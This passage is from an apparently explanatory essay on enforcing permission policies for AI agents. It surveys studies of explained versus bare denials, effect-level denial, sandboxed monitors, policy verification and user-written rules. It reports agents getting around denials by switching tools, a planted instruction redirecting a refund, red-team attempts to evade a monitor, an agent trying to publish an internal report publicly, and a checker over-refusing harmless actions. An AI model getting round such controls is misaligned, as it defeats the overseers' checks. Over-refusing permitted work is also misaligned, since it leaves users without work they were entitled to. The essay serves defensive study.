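A simulation modeled applicants' responses using data on 20,222 loan applications. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. It still lowered accuracy by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the bank refused about half of the good applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

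Hiding the rule can also help the bank, because applicants it ought to refuse sometimes guess the rule wrong and are refused. The calculation assumes that the bank sets its secret rule as if applicants knew it, but a bank that could predict their guesses could take them into account.

Applicants in this model get one attempt, while an agent can usually try again, so a wrong guess may do the agent less harm. But an honest agent can still make the same mistake as one of the simulated applicants, who would have received a loan on their true figures. Most of the decisions this applicant had seen were refusals, so they misjudged the rule, changed their figures and lost the loan. An agent that misreads unexplained denials might likewise change an acceptable request into one the policy forbids, or abandon a task the policy allows.

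### What agents do without an explanation

A host that disguises denials to prevent probing may also cause AI agents to probe more. Lian and colleagues found that agents treat a failure with no stated reason much like a technical fault.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling a denial. In its main example, a user asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but someone has planted a note in the transaction history with instructions to pay Eve. The host blocks the payment to Eve. If it also explains that the recipient doesn't match the user's request, the agent can correct the mistake and pay Bob.

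The researchers ran 70 cases with planted instructions, using one model. These are the results for runs in which the host denied at least one call:

| What the agent received | Completed the user's task | Had at least one more denial |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the denial | 50% | 56% |
| A generic message that the host had denied the call | 33% | 70% |
| No notice of the denial | 35% | 77% |

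The planted instructions succeeded in two of the 70 cases when the host gave no notice and in none under the other two versions. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference between the three versions, but these results don't suggest that giving no notice made the agent safer.

A larger experiment also supports giving explanations. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized open-weight models on customer-service tasks, with software enforcing a formal version of each company's policy. In one version, the software told the agent only that a blocked call had not run. In the other, it also told the agent which rule the call had broken and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

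With the explanations, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents went on to complete properly, by first meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% (34 actions) to only 9.1% (48 actions). The share of tasks they completed rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

The same study offers a rough check on whether explanations help agents find gaps. Another language model looked for cases where the software had allowed an action that broke the company's written policy. It flagged 5.6% of runs with bare denials and 6.5% of runs with explanations, a difference that could again be due to chance. Some of the flagged runs exposed requirements that the formal rules had left out, but the checking model flagged others by mistake. The agents were trying to serve customers, so these figures don't show what an agent could do with the explanations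 if it set out to find a gap.

Leaving a refusal unexplained may matter less when an agent is only looking for information. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, two agents said they had no answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal from the search tool, 79.4% after an empty list of results, and 83.7% after an explained refusal. An agent can reasonably stop when a search finds nothing, but if a payment fails, it still has a bill to pay.

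The hints in Sankar and colleagues' experiment described what the policy required, so an agent that followed them did what the company wanted. Lian and colleagues' agents, by contrast, received hints that led them to get around a denial.

### Explaining what is still missing

Long before AI agents, security researchers were looking for a compromise between explaining nothing about a denial and disclosing the whole policy. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) describes a system called Know, which tells users how they could gain access without revealing more of the policy than its owner permits. Know represents the policy as a decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ending in "allow" or "deny". Cost functions help it choose which options to suggest, and a second set of rules, the meta-policy, controls what it may disclose.

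Suppose a laboratory admits only staff, and only after nine in the morning. A member of staff who arrives at eight could learn that they should come back in an hour. If the meta-policy lets only staff see the opening hours, a visitor who arrives at the same time would learn nothing about them.

*EXTree* (2026) reports that structured explanations of denials are still rare in systems that base access on attributes such as a person's role or the time of day. It names Know as one of the two earliest systems to give them.

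The people who maintain a policy need explanations too. Xu et al. (2017) found that system administrators handling complaints about denied access often resorted to trial and error and granted too much access when they lacked information about the cause. Poor explanations can therefore create gaps that a searching agent might find. AWS's encoded messages avoid this problem if the administrator has permission to decode them.

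*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives agents guidance before they run into a denial. The system first converts a company's written policy into a map of the steps that each kind of request requires. Whenever a customer sends a message, a second language model finds the first unfinished step and gives the agent its next instruction, such as to confirm the customer's identity.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguided agent and with PolicyGuard, a system that steps in only when the agent tries to change something. All three used the model GPT 5.4. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts:

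| Type of company | No guidance | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

On average, PolicyGuide raised the rate from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the telecom tasks, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% for the other two companies. When the right response was to refuse the customer, guided agents' success rate also rose, from 44% to 72% for the telecom company and from 75% to 92% for the airline, although PolicyGuard reached 100% for the latter.

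The agents already had the policy in writing, so PolicyGuide did not achieve this by revealing secret rules. Kang and colleagues also tried putting the complete map in the agent's instructions and removing the second model. With the map, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 32.5% of 40 telecom tasks, compared with 25% without the map and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. On 40 retail tasks, the map reduced that rate from 57.5% to 35%, while PolicyGuide raised it to 72.5%. The agents benefited most from being told the next requirement at the right moment, and a company can tell them that without disclosing its whole policy.

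PolicyGuide can't replace an enforced policy because it blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. An agent that ignored the guidance and repeated the blocked call before the customer's next message would succeed.

A host that enforces a policy can give the same kind of guidance when it denies an action. If an agent tries to pay $16,000, for example, the host could reply that this payment needs a second approver, without mentioning the $10,000 limit. An honest agent then knows what to do, and the second approval serves the purpose of the rule. If the host told the agent to keep each payment below $10,000, it would be showing the agent how to get around the rule.

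## Can the gaps be closed instead of hidden?

Query budgets, auditing and opacity are meant to stop an agent from finding gaps. A company can also try to remove the gaps, so that its rules permit only what it would accept. The agent could then ask as many questions as it liked, because any permitted action it found would be acceptable to the company. For example, if the rules capped the total that one person could pay on each invoice, an agent that learned the exact cap still couldn't settle a $16,000 invoice without a second approver.

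Rules like that are hard to write. A denial is the easiest place to start, because the host has already identified one effect that the policy forbids.

### Making a denial cover every route

After refusing a call, a host usually evaluates the next one without considering the refusal. Lian and colleagues argue for what they call effect-level denial, in which a denial blocks the refused call's effect for the rest of the session, whichever tool the agent tries next. If Dₜ is the set of effects the host has denied by step t, no call after step t may produce an effect in Dₜ.

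They compared this with other defences, using four of the nine models from their main experiments. For each of eleven versions of the host, each model went through the 43 scenarios three times with a denial and three times with a technical fault, making 11,352 runs in total. The failed call came with a hint to use another tool, unless the defence removed that hint. The table shows the main results for the four models combined. The figures for no defence and for removing every hint come from the earlier experiments.

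| Defence | Bypass rate, high-risk scenarios | Recovery rate, ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Remove hints from all failures | 18% | 34% |
| Label the denial | 44% | 77% |
| Add a rule to the agent's instructions | 39% | 71% |
| Have a second model review each call | 7% | 9% |
| Remove hints from denials and remember denied effects | 0% | 82% |

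Removing hints from denials prevented most bypasses with almost no downside. The remaining 18% came from agents that found the other tool by themselves. The host can remove the hints because it can distinguish denials from faults. If a tool checks permissions itself and writes its own refusal, the host may be unable to make that distinction, so the tool's developer would have to leave the hint out.

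The labelled denial included the name of the forbidden effect and a statement that the denial applied to every tool, and it moved the hint to a separate field. The agent's instructions included a note that suggestions in this field did not grant permission. With these changes, gpt-6-luna's bypass rate fell from 72% to 26%, but gpt-4o-mini still bypassed 96% of high-risk denials.

The reviewing model, gpt-4o-mini, blocked 90% of the calls it checked that followed a denial and 88% of those that followed a fault, even though its instructions permitted switching tools after a fault. It had to tell denials from faults using the same text the agent saw.

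The zero in the last row follows from the test's design. Each scenario included a script that recognised any call producing the denied effect. Lian and colleagues used this script to count bypasses, and the host's memory used the same script to determine which calls to refuse, so the host refused every call that would have counted as a bypass. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their claim to hosts that can recognise the denied effect.

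The steady recovery rate also offers limited reassurance. In a run with a technical fault, the host had denied nothing, so its memory was empty and could not have blocked a recovery. A harder test would combine a denial with a technical fault, for example by refusing one payment to a supplier and then making a different, legitimate payment to the same supplier fail because of a network error.

In the experiment, the host's memory had to refuse a call in 61% of the runs with a denial when the hints stayed in place, and in 15% when the host removed them. A real host's memory will sometimes fail to recognise a forbidden effect, so it helps if agents attempt fewer of them.

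### How much a real host can recognise

A host can't easily tell from a shell command's text what the command will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs the command in isolation first. The monitor uses a disposable layer over the computer's files, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds any outgoing network traffic. It translates what it observes into a small set of actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

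Tether also tracks where data came from. In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but may not send a confidential inventory there. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report file the inventory's "sensitive" label. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files, so the policy's author doesn't have to foresee each route.

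The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could fully trace, and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Auto mode stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) when Tether's policy was added to its instructions, but it also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

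These results are impressive, but they cover only fully traced actions, which leaves out many runs. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a person or program to judge the content of the agent's work. For instance, an agent that inserts a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit does nothing unusual at the operating-system level. In many other runs, the agent used databases or background programs. Tether can detect and block their use, but it can't yet trace what happens inside them. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on new tasks.

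Some of Tether's false alarms occur because it cautiously treats data as copied whenever a program reads one file and then writes another. An agent that searches every file on a computer for a word will appear to have read all the secrets, and Tether will block what the agent does next. This caused 17 of the 74 mistakes.

Many effects that companies care about do not happen on the agent's computer. Tether could detect a request to a payment service, but not whether two payments settle the same invoice. A host could instead sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model do this from the tools' descriptions. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its labels for what each tool could do exactly matched human reviewers' labels in 69% of cases,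 and its main label matched in 90%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary selection. But a description covers only what a tool can do in general, and the developer who wrote it may have made mistakes.

### Proving things about a policy before using it

A company can look for mistakes in its rules before any agent runs. Developers often test a policy with sample requests, such as whether Alice can view a particular document, but they may never try the request that would reveal a mistake. Formal analysis covers every possible request. A program translates the policy into a mathematical formula, and a solver looks for values that make it true. To check whether only a photo's owner can view it, the solver searches for a viewing request from someone else that the policy allows. It either finds such a request, called a counterexample, or proves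 that none exists.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a public tool that does this for Cedar, the language companies use to write rules for AWS's gateway. AWS has proved that the tool's translation into formulas is correct, so any counterexample is real, and a property that passes the check has no exceptions. The proof matters because, as Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert*, small errors in the translation can silently invalidate the results and are hard to catch by testing.

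When a company attaches a policy to the gateway, AWS runs the analysis automatically and rejects the policy if it finds a logical error. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows refunds only to customers whose status is both gold and platinum, so nobody can get a refund. Another rule allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

The public tool can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a company offers bulk discounts on everything except limited-edition products, and someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount, even though the new rule looks stricter because it has an extra condition. The tool reports that the new policy is "more permissive".

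For standard Cedar policies, these checks cover one request at a time. The analysis could prove that no single transfer of $10,000 or more goes through without a second approver, and the proof would still be correct if an agent made two $8,000 transfers without one.

A proof can cover whole sequences if the policy keeps track of earlier actions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy for runs of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches an agent that hasn't already seen secret data. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified them. Harrison and colleagues' theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but not proofs about a particular policy. Some of the restrictions Pandey and colleagues describe still can't be checked exactly this way, because that requires comparing separate runs.

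The proofs also assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command does. If it misses a way of copying a file, the policy's guarantee does not apply to copies made that way.

### Checking an agent's actions against its task

Many limits on an agent come from the user's request or a project's written instructions, and no solver can read either. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in public software projects. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about the order of actions, such as not saving a change to the shared code before running the tests.

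Their system, FAVA, divides the work between a language model and a solver. The model reads the task and lists what the user wants, which data need protection, which actions are forbidden and what must happen first. Ordinary software turns this list into a graph that shows how data could move between the agent's steps. Just before each action with an outside effect, the solver checks the graph against the policy. A rule against sending secrets over the network, for example, becomes a condition on every step v:

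¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])

H[v, secret] means secret data has reached the step, and A[v, net:send] means the step has permission to send data over the network. The two can't both be true. Before any checks, the system reads the task, which took an average of 18.9 seconds in one test. Each check then typically takes less than a millisecond.

The solver's guarantee covers only what is in the graph. In one case, the language model missed a project's testing requirements, so the solver had no rule to apply and allowed an action it should have blocked. In another, a user asked for an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA blocked the message because it treated the quotation as new abuse.

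Across 801 test cases, FAVA made the right decision 90.5% of the time and blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked. It allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones, because it refuses whenever a task looks sensitive or ambiguous. The rate was much lower on the two benchmarks whose tasks were written in ordinary language, where FAVA allowed 3 of 72 harmless cases. A program that blocked everything would have matched FAVA's accuracy on one of these benchmarks (84.4%) and beaten it on the other (92.6% against 90.8%).

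FAVA made no mistakes on the other 225 cases, but 190 of these came with evidence about the agent's actions that the benchmark had already labelled. The solver seems to work well when it has the right information, but getting that information from an ordinary request is still an unsolved problem.

### Someone still has to state the intention

An analyser can recognise a rule that allows every request as a probable mistake. It can't detect on its own that a company set a refund limit of $5,000 when it meant $500, because either limit makes a consistent rule. Someone has to specify that refunds above $500 are forbidden, or supply an older policy for comparison.

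*AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a Cedar policy and corrects it whenever Cedar's verifier finds a fault. When the researchers supplied a formal statement of what each policy should do, the system met it in all 221 tasks. In a test of how well the system captured people's intentions, its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly. A policy can therefore pass every check and still be wrong if the checks don't match what people intended.

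Even a plain-language statement of what is allowed can help a lot. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three widely used coding agents. Given only the original request, the checkers approved 67–92% of 132 actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. After the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers approved 8–26% of these actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents received the rules, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

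### Looking for gaps before the agent does

The people responsible for the policy can look for gaps with the same queries an agent would use. Before any agent gets access, they can read the rules and run as many queries as they like on a copy of the system.

*ActGov* (2026) makes this search part of writing a policy. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. A solver then looks for counterexamples that reveal a gap or a conflict, and the model revises the rules. An administrator reviews the result before the company uses it.

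Sistla and colleagues searched for gaps in Tether itself. They generated random sequences of file operations for which they already knew the right decision, and checked whether Tether reached it. They also told an agent to get around the monitor in a mock environment, either by sending out a protected file or changing a forbidden folder. The agent had ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task and up to 20 denials per round. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed the faults they found.

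Other faults may remain, since the researchers tested the last version against one model on ten tasks. But each fault they found had a specific cause, such as a file operation that Tether had failed to record, which they could fix permanently.

Repairs to a classifier are less predictable. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode and used the successful attacks to improve it. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

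Anyone searching for gaps needs a way to recognise them. In Tether's tests this was easy, because the researchers had already decided which files the agent must not send. A program that tries combinations of payments would find thousands that the rules permit, including two payments of $8,000, and nobody could pick out the improper ones without knowing what the company owed. The owner of a policy can at least ask the people who wrote it what they meant to allow, which an agent with only a policy oracle can't do.

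A host's logs could narrow the search for gaps. When a denial is soon followed by a successful call with a similar effect, the second call is either a legitimate workaround or the use of a gap, and a company could review these pairs regularly. The review would miss any agent that found a gap without first being denied.

### Work that nobody can describe in advance

All these methods depend on people being able to decide beforehand what an agent may do. That is realistic for a narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that simple software checks could enforce many of the requirements for agents with a specific role, usually with little downside. One such check blocks every other tool until the customer has proved their identity.

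A general assistant is harder to write rules for because its user may ask for almost anything. SELinux has a more limited task, controlling what programs on a Linux computer may do, yet Sistla and colleagues note that security experts took about five years to develop practical policies for it.

People may also prefer not to decide in advance. Yan asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

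The group with rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the excessive actions. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every action, and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer's. Most of these participants used their rules to postpone the decision, and then often made it badly. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the group with rules did worse.

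Denial by default covers part of what the rules leave out. It also makes mistakes easier to notice, because users soon complain if an administrator forgets to permit something, whereas nobody may notice an accidental permission until someone uses it. But the complaints create pressure to loosen the rules. In June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed every command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores these broad rules while it is on.

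The host can ask a person about cases that rules can't settle. AWS says human approval "will always have a role", but warns that relying on it as the main control leads to fatigue. Human approval works better for unusual events. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Probably nobody would have thought to write a rule for that exact sequence, but a person could see the problem immediately.

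A host could handle the split invoice in the same way. It can detect a second payment to the same supplier on the same day, but it may not be able to determine whether the company owes both amounts. If the host pauses the second payment and shows a second approver both invoices, or the same invoice twice, the approver can tell whether both amounts are owed.
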